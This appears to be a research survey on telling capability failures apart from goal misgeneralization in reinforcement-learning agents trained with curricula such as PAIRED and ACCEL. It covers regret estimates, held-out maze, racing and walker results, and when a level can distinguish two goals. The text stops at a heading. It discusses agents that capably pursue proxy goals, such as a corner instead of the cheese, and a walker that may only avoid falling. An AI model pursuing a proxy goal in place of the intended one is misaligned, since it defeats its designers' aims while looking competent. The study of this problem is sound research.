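# Measuring goal robustness and capability robustness separately in agents trained by automatic environment design

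## Curriculum-trained agents and the two ways they can fail

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. An agent that does well on one maze or race track often fails on another that differs only slightly. Researchers therefore train agents on many versions of a task, and since 2020 some have used a second algorithm to keep choosing versions that target the agent's current weaknesses. Researchers then test the trained agent on versions it has never encountered and record how much reward it collects.

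An agent may do poorly in that test either because it lost its skill in the new surroundings or because it kept the skill but used it to pursue something the designer did not want. *Capability robustness* means keeping the skill to act effectively in new surroundings, whatever the goal. *Goal robustness* means continuing to direct that skill at the designer's intended goal. Reward alone is not enough to tell which of the two an agent lacks.

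### Levels, policies and returns

In a simple example, a simulated mouse is placed in a small walled grid with one piece of cheese. At each step the mouse moves one square up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt; every other step earns 0. Each arrangement of walls, starting square and cheese is a *level*. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses this word for any fully specified configuration of an environment, such as a maze or a race track. *Held-out levels* are those the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for the test.

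The mouse's *policy* is its rule for acting: it assigns a probability to each move, given what the mouse observes. In practice a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network so that moves which led to reward become more likely. The *return* is the total reward of an attempt, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected return of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ as a discounted sum of rewards, which written out term by term is

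$$V(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\,\big]$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the first move, $r_1$ the reward for the second and so on, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever is random in the attempt, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The count starts at 0, so the first move carries the weight $\gamma^0=1$ and the twelfth carries $\gamma^{11}$. Suppose the cheese is 12 steps away and $\gamma=0.999$. A mouse that takes the shortest route then earns $0.999^{11}$, about 0.989. A mouse that wanders and arrives on step 60 still earns about 0.943, and a mouse that never arrives earns 0.

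### Letting an algorithm choose the levels

The usual way to vary training levels is *domain randomization*, in which the programmer chooses one fixed distribution over levels and samples every training level from it. For the maze, this could mean placing wall blocks on random squares. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) object in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that randomly placed blocks rarely form proper walls, so an agent may train for a long time without seeing anything like a real maze. The distribution also doesn't change as the agent improves.

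Their alternative was *unsupervised environment design* (UED). The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the obstacles, but doesn't have to specify how often each setting should occur. An algorithm, often called the teacher, picks settings that suit the current agent. Training on the resulting levels changes the agent's policy, and the teacher then picks new settings for the changed agent. This repeats until the policy settles or the computing budget runs out. The sequence of levels is called a *curriculum*.

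Domain randomization is a limiting case of the same scheme. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, describe it as a teacher with a constant utility function. All levels have equal value, so the teacher chooses among them at random, regardless of how the agent behaves. In UED proper, the agent's behaviour does influence which levels come next, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that this feedback makes the learning problem shift during training. It also means that nobody can know in advance which levels an agent will train on. Two runs of the same method that differ only in their random seed may train on quite different sets of levels, which matters when assessing what an agent had the chance to learn.

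### Regret

A teacher needs some measure of which levels are worth the agent's time, and low return is a bad one. An algorithm that looks for the levels on which the agent scores worst can simply wall the cheese in. Dennis and colleagues show mazes with unreachable goals as the product of just such an adversary. They proposed *regret* instead, the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent gets there:

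$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

In the maze with the cheese 12 steps away, a mouse that never reaches it has a regret of 0.989 − 0 = 0.989. A mouse that arrives on step 60 has a regret of about 0.046. If walls seal off the cheese, even the best achievable return is 0, so the regret is 0 and a teacher that maximizes regret gains nothing by building the level.

Discounting adds a further tilt. Cheese 100 steps away is worth at most $0.999^{99}$, about 0.906, so a mouse that fails there has slightly less regret than a mouse that fails at 12 steps. This is the sense in which regret favours, as *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it, the easiest levels that the agent cannot yet solve. A teacher that chases regret and an agent that tries to reduce it are together aiming at *minimax expected regret*: the agent's worst expected regret, over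 all possible distributions of levels, should be as small as possible. (Whether real training gets there is another matter; the guarantees assume an idealized equilibrium between the two.)

### How three methods pick levels

The formula includes the best achievable return, which is easy to compute for a toy maze with a shortest-path algorithm but usually unknown in other environments. UED methods therefore rely on estimates, and they differ in which estimate they use and where they get their levels.

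PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which Dennis and colleagues introduced along with UED, trains the agent of interest, the protagonist, alongside a second agent, the antagonist. Both attempt every level the teacher generates, and the teacher's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. This reward is 0.989 if the antagonist takes the shortest route to the cheese and the protagonist never finds it, and zero if neither can reach it.

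Robust prioritized level replay, from Jiang and colleagues, has no learned generator. It draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with high estimates in a *level buffer*, from which it picks levels to replay. The method updates the agent's policy only on replayed levels and discards the experience from new random levels after scoring them. Jiang and colleagues call this counterintuitive because the agent learns from less data, but their analysis suggests that also learning from the random levels can lead the agent to policies that do well in unstructured mazes at the expense of robustness elsewhere.

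ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), by Parker-Holder and colleagues, keeps that buffer and adds mutation. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few small edits to the level, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal, and stores the edited version only if the agent's estimated regret on it is high. The method relies on the assumption that small edits change regret only a little, so most neighbours of a useful level are also useful.

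These regret estimates can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that when PAIRED generated car-racing tracks, it often drifted towards simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. One of the scores they use for replay is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus the return its network predicts for that level. If a mouse has never reached the cheese on a level and its network has learned to predict failure there, the highest return is 0 and the prediction is close to 0. The estimated regret is then close to 0, as it would be for an impossible level, although the true regret is 0.989.

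Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that existing approximations of regret miss challenging levels, a problem that worsens as environments grow, and propose a new one. Other researchers have moved away from regret for tasks whose only outcomes are success and failure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses *learnability*, which gives the highest rank to levels that the agent solves some of the time.

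### When the cheese moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a mouse on levels where the walls varied but the cheese was always in the top right corner. The *intended goal*, which the designer wants and the training reward expresses, is to reach the cheese. "Go to the top right corner" is a *proxy goal*, which calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in some new levels.

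There is nothing wrong with the reward here. It pays for cheese and only for cheese. But a mouse that follows the cheese rule and a mouse that follows the corner rule collect identical rewards on every training level, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either. Which rule the network ends up with depends on other things, and Langosco and colleagues expect it to lean towards whichever is easier to learn. (Talk of an agent "pursuing" a goal is a description of behaviour. The mouse acts as though the corner were what paid, and nothing follows about wishes.)

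Then the experimenter moves the cheese to a side passage, 12 steps from the start and well off the route to the corner.

| What the mouse does | Return | Capability | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route to the cheese | 0.989 | kept | intended |
| Takes a direct route to the corner and stays there | 0 | kept | proxy |
| Gets stuck in a dead end | 0 | lost | cannot tell |

The mouse in the corner and the mouse in the dead end have the same return and the same regret, so only their paths distinguish them. The mouse in the corner is a case of *goal misgeneralization*: it acts capably in a new level while behaving as if it pursued the proxy goal. The mouse in the dead end has a capability failure, and its behaviour is no evidence about its goal because it might have been heading for either the cheese or the corner. An experimenter can therefore measure goal robustness only on levels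 where the agent is still capable enough to reach a destination.

A high return can mislead as well. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse runs into it and earns the full return. A mouse that visits the corner first, wanders off and reaches the cheese on step 60 still earns 0.943, which in a table of averages looks like slightly inefficient navigation. Only *distinguishing* levels can expose a proxy goal, because on them some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the intended goal.

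Varying the walls makes the mouse a better navigator, but as long as the cheese stays in the same place, going to the cheese and going to that place earn the same reward. A UED method can separate these two goals only if it can find or build levels with the cheese somewhere else.

The difference between the two failures matters because one can do more harm than the other. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incapable agent risks only accidents, while an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

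### Where the distinction came from

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described this idea before the experiments, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper is about networks that search for good actions using an internal objective that training never specified directly. This objective may agree with the reward on the training data but differ from it elsewhere, in which case the system's capabilities generalize but its objective does not. The paper's toy example is also a maze. All the doors in training are red, and the agent is rewarded for reaching a door. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go reliably to the blue doors or just as reliably to the red objects.

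*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) replaces the single scale on which people usually rate robustness with two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment. Mikulik developed the framing with Hubinger and others who had co-written the earlier paper, and he linked its two failure modes to a distinction Paul Christiano had already drawn between benign and malign failures. More robustness is always better on a single scale, but with two axes one might prefer a system that gets totally confused in new situations to one that stays competent at the wrong thing. Mikulik conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure yet. In a comment, a reader, William_S, proposed measuring capability by inferring a reward function from the agent's behaviour in the new situations, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to match the agent on that reward.

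Hubinger's 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines "capability robustness" and "objective robustness" in terms of an agent's *behavioural objective*, the objective that its behaviour appears to optimize. An agent is capability robust if it does well on its behavioural objective even off the training distribution. It is objective robust if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would also be acceptable by the standard of the objective it was trained under. The first experimenters, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, kept the term and reported "objective robustness failures" in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues replaced this with "goal misgeneralization", a term they took from Rohin Shah and co-authors.

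Definitions based on the behavioural objective have a problem, which the 2019 paper partly acknowledges. Every system has a behavioural objective, and even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. In the same way, the stuck mouse perfectly achieves the goal "stand in this dead end", so the definition rules out capability failures.

Experimenters get around this by naming the candidate goals, cheese and corner, beforehand and checking which one the behaviour fits. This makes the distinction usable, but the test covers only the proxies somebody thought of. Langosco and colleagues had this problem with another agent, which had learned in a platform game to run to the right-hand end of the level. It might equally have been heading for the tall wall there, and they needed further experiments to favour the first reading.

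## What scores on held-out mazes, tracks and terrain have shown

Experimenters usually test a curriculum-trained agent by stopping training, putting the agent on held-out levels and recording either its return or its *solve rate*, the share of attempts in which it completes the task. Researchers call this *zero-shot transfer* because the agent gets no practice on the test levels. Experimenters usually don't specify in advance which goals the agent might have learned. Scores on these tests rose steeply between 2020 and 2022, but how much of the rise is due to the curricula is less clear than the first results suggested.

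### The maze suite

Dennis and colleagues used MiniGrid, a software package for small grid worlds, to build the mazes that later papers reused. Each maze is a 15 × 15 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 squares for blocks, the starting square and the goal. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. In the 2020 experiments it saw only a 5 × 5 patch of squares and the direction it was facing. Jiang and colleagues enlarged the patch to 7 × 7 a year later. Until the goal appears in the patch, the agent has to search for it, using only its network's memory to keep track of where it has been.

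Only reaching the goal pays, and arriving sooner pays more. An agent that arrives on step $M$ of an attempt with a limit of $T$ steps earns

$$R_{2020}=1-0.9\,\frac{M}{T}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R_{2021}=1-\frac{M}{T}$$

depending on the paper. With a limit of 250 steps, arrival on step 50 is worth 0.82 by the 2020 formula and 0.80 by the 2021 one. Arrival on the very last step is worth 0.1 and 0. By the 2021 formula, then, an agent that finds the goal at the last moment earns exactly what an agent earns that never finds it, which is a good reason to look at solve rates for mazes and not only at returns.

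Three of the 2020 test mazes, all designed by a person to be hard, became standard. 16 Rooms requires the agent to pass through a grid of up to sixteen rooms. Labyrinth is a spiral. Maze has many branches and dead ends, so the agent has to backtrack. Dennis and colleagues also included easier tests, such as a Four Rooms level that an agent can usually complete by moving in a nearly straight line.

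Dennis and colleagues trained five agents per method from different random seeds and gave each agent ten trials on each test level. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Agents whose teacher tried to minimize their return solved them in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither. Each rate comes from only 50 trials, so 18% is nine successes, which could all have come from one agent. Still, PAIRED's teacher was never told to build a maze. Dennis and colleagues attributed the result to the agents' small viewing window, because the patches they saw in training looked much like the patches an agent sees inside a real maze.

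### How much of the gap came from the number of blocks

Jiang and colleagues pointed out that the zero for domain randomization in 2020 came from agents trained on mazes with a budget of 25 blocks, while PAIRED's teacher had 50. When they gave every method 50 blocks, domain randomization and all the replay-based methods solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million training steps, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Random mazes with that many blocks apparently contain enough corridors and corners for agents to learn from.

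Jiang and colleagues used 25 blocks for every method in their main comparison, because a test that nearly every method passes can't rank them. The comparison covered eight test mazes, with ten training runs per method and 100 attempts at each maze. The scores below are for agents after 250 million steps.

| Test maze | Domain randomization | PAIRED | Robust prioritized level replay |
|---|---|---|---|
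| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 16 Rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Perfect Maze (a new random maze each time) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Large Corridor (goal at the end of a random corridor) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mean of all eight mazes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

(The paper labels these figures returns. They are probably solve rates: another method in the same table scores 1.0 on 16 Rooms, and by the 2021 formula a return that rounds to 1.0 would require the agent to arrive within about twelve steps.)

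Robust prioritized level replay beat domain randomization by a statistically significant margin over the whole suite. It also passed PAIRED's 2020 results, which had taken three billion steps, in well under 250 million steps. On 16 Rooms, however, domain randomization did at least as well.

Three of the eight mazes were only partly held out. No agent trained on 16 Rooms, Labyrinth or Maze, but Jiang and colleagues chose their training settings by looking at average returns on them. Dennis and colleagues had used separate validation mazes for this. Tuning on the three test mazes seems to have made little difference. The table's rounded figures average 0.63 for robust replay and 0.37 for domain randomization on those three, and 0.62 and 0.38 on the other five.

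These results are fairly strong evidence that agents trained on scattered blocks can learn to get through mazes that a person designed to be difficult. They are weaker evidence about which curriculum best produces such agents, because the answer depends on how many blocks the curriculum may use and how long training lasts, and the researchers chose the block budget at which the methods' results differed.

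### Following the wall

Jiang and colleagues observed that their robust replay agent had learned to solve mazes with an approximate right-hand rule. Someone who walks with their right hand on a wall will eventually pass along every stretch of that wall. If all the walls of a maze are connected, this route covers the whole maze and passes the goal.

The wall-following rule needs no map and almost no memory, and it works the same way in a maze of any size. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, the later paper that introduced ACCEL, tested agents trained on the usual small grids in much larger random mazes. These mazes had 51 × 51 squares, or 2,601 compared with 225 in a training level, and a limit of more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL agents reached the goal in 53% of attempts and agents trained with prioritized level replay in 25%, while the agents from all the other methods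 failed. Each figure comes from five training runs with 100 attempts apiece. The successful agents again approximately followed the wall, this time on their left.

This is the most informative evidence in the maze results because it explains how the agent can succeed in a maze more than eleven times the size of any in training. The agent does the same thing at every corner, so a larger maze mostly takes longer.

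An agent that follows walls can also circle indefinitely if it starts beside walls that are not connected to the rest. All the walls in the 51 × 51 mazes are connected, which suits wall following, so the 53% solve rate there is weak evidence of how the agents would do in open spaces with scattered obstacles. It is also unclear how common the habit was. Jiang and colleagues mention left-hand wall following in one sentence, only about the agents that succeeded, and do not report how many of the ten runs showed it or how closely the agents kept to it. The 47% failure rate does not separate agents that followed the wall but ran out of time from agents that wandered in circles.

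On the standard small mazes, ACCEL came close to a perfect score, while prioritized level replay stayed below 80%. These figures are interquartile means, which drop the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and average the rest so that a few extreme runs can't distort the result. This makes them an awkward choice for studying failures, because the failures are in the lowest quarter.

### Formula One tracks

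In the mazes, an agent mostly has to search. Jiang and colleagues also built a test of continuous control, in which a simulated car has to drive a full lap. The car's network receives a 96 × 96-pixel colour image of the road around the car, seen from above, with a strip along the bottom showing the car's latest action and its return. The network outputs one number each for steering, gas and brake.

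The track has $L$ segments. The car gains $1000/L$ points the first time it touches each segment and loses 0.1 points at every time step. A car that completes a lap in 1,000 steps therefore scores 1,000 − 100 = 900.

Training tracks are smooth loops through twelve control points. The test tracks copy twenty real Formula One circuits that are too complex to describe with twelve points. Agents get 1,500 to 2,500 steps on the test tracks, compared with 1,000 in training. Each method was used in ten training runs, and the agent from each run attempted every circuit ten times.

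| Method | Mean return over 20 circuits |
|---|---|
| Robust prioritized level replay | 534 |
| Original prioritized level replay | 408 |
| Domain randomization | 341 |
| PAIRED with replay added | 293 |
| PAIRED | 19 |

For comparison, AttentionAgent, a car-racing network that other researchers had trained for 8.2 billion steps, averaged 477. Only one trained copy was available, so its average has no error estimate.

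A mean return of 534 is consistent with the car covering anywhere from about 53% to 73% of the segments on average, because it loses points for every step it takes. The time limits of the twenty circuits average 1,950 steps, so a car that used every step would lose an average of 195 points. The same mean return could come from a car that completes some laps and leaves the road early on others, or from one that gets a little over halfway every time.

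The averages also hide large differences between circuits. Robust replay scored 712 on the Mexican circuit and 228 on the Chinese one. AttentionAgent scored 835 at Monaco, compared with 486 for robust replay, but −192 on the American circuit, about what a car would score by standing still until the 2,000-step limit.

PAIRED's teacher drifted towards simple tracks, and its protagonists got so much worse during training that they could no longer drive properly even on the game's original, simpler tracks. This partly explains PAIRED's score of 19. Failure on easy tracks as well as hard ones suggests lost skill, and this is probably the clearest capability failure in the early results.

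Jiang and colleagues also looked at each run's worst attempt out of ten on every circuit. Robust replay had higher minimum returns than the other methods on many circuits, including the difficult Russian and American ones. This was an early step towards judging agents by their worst results, although it used a fixed list of tracks chosen by people. Three of the tracks, the Italian, German and Singaporean circuits, were also used for tuning.

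### Rough ground for a two-legged walker

BipedalWalker is a two-dimensional simulation in which a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* let the teacher vary eight features of the ground, then tested the walkers on the standard easy and hard courses and on courses that each isolate one kind of obstacle. After one to two billion training steps, ACCEL agents averaged close to 75% of the best possible return over ten runs. That was almost three times the score of prioritized level replay, the next best method.

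A second experiment used only five features and reported solve rates, which are easier to interpret. It included ALP-GMM, an older curriculum method that keeps adjusting the terrain based on the agent's recent performance.

| Test course | Prioritized level replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (never in training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
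| Standard hard course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extreme combinations | 1% | 2% | 12% |

Each figure is a mean over ten runs with 100 attempts each, or 1,000 attempts each for the extreme combinations. The ALP-GMM walkers can evidently cross pits but not stumps, which a single average would have hidden. Stairs are the only obstacle in the table that no walker in this experiment had met in training, and the best agents succeeded far less often on them, with even ACCEL falling to 12%. So most of the table measures skill on familiar kinds of obstacle.

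The paper speculates that agents trained with the weaker methods in the eight-feature experiment may face so many hopeless levels that they learn only to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling and stop trying to walk forward. This failure would differ from clumsiness, because the agent would have some skill at balancing but use it for something other than crossing the course. The explanation would be easy to check by counting how many failed attempts end in a fall and how many end with the robot upright near the start. The published scores don't settle the question, and the paper's plots of test performance during training leave out negative returns, where many of the falls would appear.

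### Judging an agent by its worst levels

By 2024, researchers routinely trained agents on random or evolved levels, tested them on the hand-designed suite and reported the mean score. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) objected both to how the methods choose training levels and to how researchers test the trained agents.

They criticize the regret estimates used in training. To test them, they took the best agent trained with prioritized level replay in JaxNav, a robot-navigation simulator they had built. The robot receives laser distance readings, its own speed and the direction of its goal, and it moves continuously instead of square by square. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from never solved to always solved, and compared each level's estimated regret with the agent's success rate on it.

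True regret should fall as the success rate rises, but the estimate based on the agent's best return so far rose slightly. Another estimate, which averages how far outcomes exceeded the network's predictions, was so noisy that it gave high priority to levels the agent had already mastered as well as to useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that a robot with such a limited view can't predict its own return well, and both estimates depend on that prediction. Their detailed analysis covers only one agent in one simulator, but Mead and colleagues' later criticism of such estimates is consistent with it.

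Their remedy was to rank levels by *learnability*, the measure that *Dreaming in Code* (2026) also uses:

$$\text{learnability}=p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, a level it solves nine times out of ten scores 0.09, and a level it always or never solves scores 0. Their method, Sampling For Learnability, tries the current agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest scores and trains on a mixture of these and fresh random levels.

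Their objection to the tests is that hand-designed levels are arbitrary. Doing well on a spiral and a tree of dead ends doesn't show that an agent does well in general. It also fails to check the main selling point of regret-based training, which is that the agent should cope even with the worst levels that are still solvable. So they proposed to look for each agent's worst levels directly. The procedure has four steps:

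1. Sample 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones.
2. Run the agent ten times on each.
3. Pick out the $\alpha\%$ of levels on which it did worst.
4. Run it again on those levels and report the average success rate of the new runs.

The result is the *conditional value at risk*, a measure that risk analysts use for the average outcome in the bad tail. If $W_\alpha$ is the set of levels from step 3 and $\hat p(\theta)$ is the agent's success rate on level $\theta$ in the new runs, then

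$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{|W_\alpha|}\sum_{\theta\in W_\alpha}\hat p(\theta)$$

Without the repeat in step 4, the measure would be badly biased. Suppose an agent solves every level with probability 0.9, so it has no weak spots. In ten attempts at each level, it will still succeed six times or fewer on about 1.3% of levels through bad luck, or around 128 levels out of 10,000. The worst 1% of levels would then appear to have a success rate of 60% or less, but new runs on the same levels would bring the figure back to about 90%.

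The methods differed more on the worst levels than on average. With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods did about equally well when $\alpha$ was 100%, which is the mean over all sampled levels, but Sampling For Learnability was clearly ahead on the worst levels. In MiniGrid, most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed mazes but differed on the worst-level test. Scores on those mazes had varied widely between methods in 2021 but barely differed three years later, at least with these implementations and amounts of training. With several robots moving at once, the established curriculum methods did no better than domain randomization.

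As a control, Rutherford and colleagues also trained an agent on solvable levels ranked by its true failure rate, which is close to ranking them by true regret. In single-robot JaxNav, that agent matched the agent trained with their own method on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test set. It therefore seems that regret is a good guide when it can be computed, and that the problem is in how it is estimated.

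The worst-level test has a limit of its own, because the worst levels come out of a random sample. Random blocks seldom form a long spiral or a deep tree of dead ends, so an agent could have no bad tail among 10,000 random levels and still fail in Labyrinth. Hand-designed levels reach places that random sampling doesn't, and random sampling finds weaknesses that no designer thought of. A careful evaluation would want both. (Rutherford and colleagues do report both, and they accept that hand-designed levels illustrate performance on tasks people care about.)

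### How much skill a score demonstrates

A high solve rate is good evidence of skill when agents without that skill do badly on the same levels. Success in Four Rooms is weak evidence, because walking roughly straight is usually enough. Success in Labyrinth is stronger evidence, because in the 2020 experiments, agents with the same kind of network solved it in at most 10% of trials when they had trained with domain randomization or a return-minimizing teacher. The 51 × 51 mazes are better still, because most methods failed there altogether and an agent is unlikely to find one square among thousands by chance within the limit. On levels like these, a solve rate is a lower bound on skill, so an agent that reaches the goal in 53% of attempts can navigate at least that well.

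The score doesn't work as an upper bound in the same way. An agent that failed may have been unable to reach the goal or may have been doing something else, and telling these apart requires knowing what it did. The papers report many facts about the levels, such as the number of blocks and the length of the shortest path, and some about successful behaviour. Dennis and colleagues tracked the length of the mazes their agents solved, and Jiang and colleagues measured how compressible an agent's sequence of moves was, finding that the moves became more regular as the agent grew more decisive. For failures, the papers mostly give only the number. Rutherford and colleagues give the most detail, charting how many levels one method solves often and another seldom, but these charts still show only how often an agent reaches the goal. Like Dennis and colleagues, they also put recordings or visualizations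 of their agents online. Viewers can watch some of the behaviour there, but watching a few runs doesn't replace counting where hundreds of them ended.

A small experiment in the appendix of *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* shows the gap clearly. Agents crossed a 7 × 7 grid that could contain lava, and they could see the whole grid. One test room had no lava or obstacles, only the goal. ACCEL agents scored 1.0 there, which is perhaps unsurprising because their training had started in empty rooms. PAIRED agents scored 0.77, averaged over five runs of 100 trials each. Obstacles can't explain the lower score, and the paper's table doesn't record where the agents went.

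## Why these scores rarely reveal which goal an agent pursues

Knowing where the PAIRED agents went in that empty room would help only if the goals they might have had led to different places. The same holds for any test level. A result is evidence for one goal over another only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{cheese goal}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{corner goal}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{cheese goal})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{corner goal})}\times\frac{P(\text{cheese goal})}{P(\text{corner goal})}$$

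Suppose a skilled mouse reaches its goal in 95% of attempts. If the cheese is in the corner, a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker both reach it 95% of the time, so even a thousand successes on such levels don't change the odds of one goal over the other. If the cheese is in a side passage instead, a corner-seeker might reach it by accident in 10% of attempts. One success there multiplies the odds that the mouse is seeking cheese by 9.5, and one failure divides them by 18.

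### Levels that can separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give this idea a formal definition. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy goal, both written as reward functions, and let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return when $R$ is what pays. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\arg\max_\pi$ stands for the set of policies with the highest return, so the formula means that every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than $C$:

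$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\not\subseteq\Big\{\pi: V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ge\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\Big\}$$

A single small maze is enough to show the cases:

```
# # # # # # #
# D . . . K #
# # # A B # #
# # # S # # #
# # # # # # #
```

The mouse starts at S, and K is the top right corner. K and D are each four moves from S. Two shortest routes lead to K, one along the top row and one through B, and both pass through A. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for eating the cheese, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches K. The discount factor is 0.999, and the attempt continues after either event.

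| Cheese at | Are corner-optimal policies also cheese-optimal? | Class of level | What a corner-optimal mouse earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | All of them, and the reverse holds too | non-distinguishing | 0.997 |
| A | All of them, but the reverse fails | non-distinguishing | 1 |
| B | Only those that go through B | distinguishing | 0 to 0.999 |
| D | None | distinguishing | 0 to 0.993 |

With the cheese at A, a mouse that eats it and stops fully achieves the cheese goal but does nothing for the corner goal. The level still counts as non-distinguishing because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made the definitions asymmetric. They want to know whether training on a level discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy at the expense of the intended goal, not the reverse.

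With the cheese at D, a mouse that settles in the corner earns 0. But another mouse could touch the corner on move 4, turn round and reach the cheese on move 8. The second mouse is just as good at the corner goal but earns 0.993, compared with 0.997 for going straight to the cheese. The full name in the paper is "possibly proxy *C*-distinguishing" because some proxy-optimal policies do badly, but a given one may not.

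The constant $C$ sets how large the loss must be for a level to count as distinguishing. If $C=0$, every level falls into one of the two classes, but with a larger $C$, some levels fall into neither. For example, suppose a proxy rewards reaching the cheese only after a visit to the corner. With the cheese at D, every optimal policy for that proxy loses about 0.004, so the level is distinguishing at $C=0$ but not at $C=0.1$.

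The definitions are based on returns, but an observer can sometimes learn more from the agent's path. With the cheese at A, every corner-optimal mouse earns the full return, though anyone watching would see it eat the cheese and continue to K. They would see this only because the attempt continues after the mouse eats the cheese, whereas the standard mazes end as soon as the agent reaches the goal. If eating the cheese ended the attempt here, no policy could reach K, so even standing still would formally be "optimal" for the corner goal, and the level would become distinguishing.

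### What the standard suites can separate

The maze, track and terrain suites are older than these definitions, and the classification that follows is inferred from each environment's rules rather than taken from a published result. The definitions assume a policy that observes the whole level, but a maze agent sees only a small patch, so "optimal" here means the best an agent can do with what it sees.

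Each test maze contains one goal object, which in MiniGrid is a green square. The agent receives separate numbers for the square's type and colour. The goals "reach the rewarded object", "reach the green square" and "end the attempt as early as possible" require exactly the same moves on every maze in the suite, so neither the agent's scores nor its paths can reveal which of them it pursues.

The mazes give better evidence about other candidate goals. An agent heading for a memorized square would fail in any maze where the goal is elsewhere. An agent trying to visit as many new squares as possible would leave the goal until last, because stepping on it ends the attempt, so frequent early success is evidence against that aim. On Large Corridor, however, an agent that searches the ends of corridors does as well as one that tries to find the goal. And where all the walls connect and the corridors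 are one square wide, an agent can succeed by following walls, even if its network doesn't respond to goals.

On the race tracks, the intended goal is to cover new segments of road, and the obvious alternative is to follow the road. These goals lead to different behavior when the car skids past a segment. On a track with 250 segments, each new segment earns 4 points, which equals the penalty for 40 time steps. An agent that pursues the intended goal should therefore turn back if that takes fewer than 40 steps, while one that only follows the road drives on. A difference of 4 points on a lap worth about 900 won't show up in an average over twenty circuits.

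Jiang and colleagues kept the strip of the image that displays the car's return because agents performed better with the full image, so an agent could also have the goal of increasing the displayed return. That goal matches the intended one on every track. The goal of driving counterclockwise also fits the training tracks, because the car always starts out facing that way.

On rough ground, the agent is rewarded for forward progress and there is no competing destination. The walker in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* doesn't receive its own coordinates, only laser readings, joint angles and contacts. "Move forward", "get away from the start" and "reach the far end" are therefore the same task. "Avoid falling" is different because a robot can satisfy it by standing still, so every course distinguishes that goal from moving forward.

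| Suite | Proxies that a score could expose | Proxies that a score can hardly expose, if at all |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Go to a fixed place; visit as many squares as possible | Reach the green square; end the attempt early; follow the wall, if all walls connect |
| Race tracks | Stay on the road (standing still is enough) | Follow the road; make the displayed return rise |
| Rough ground | Avoid falling | Get away from the start; reach the far end |

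### What a low score leaves open

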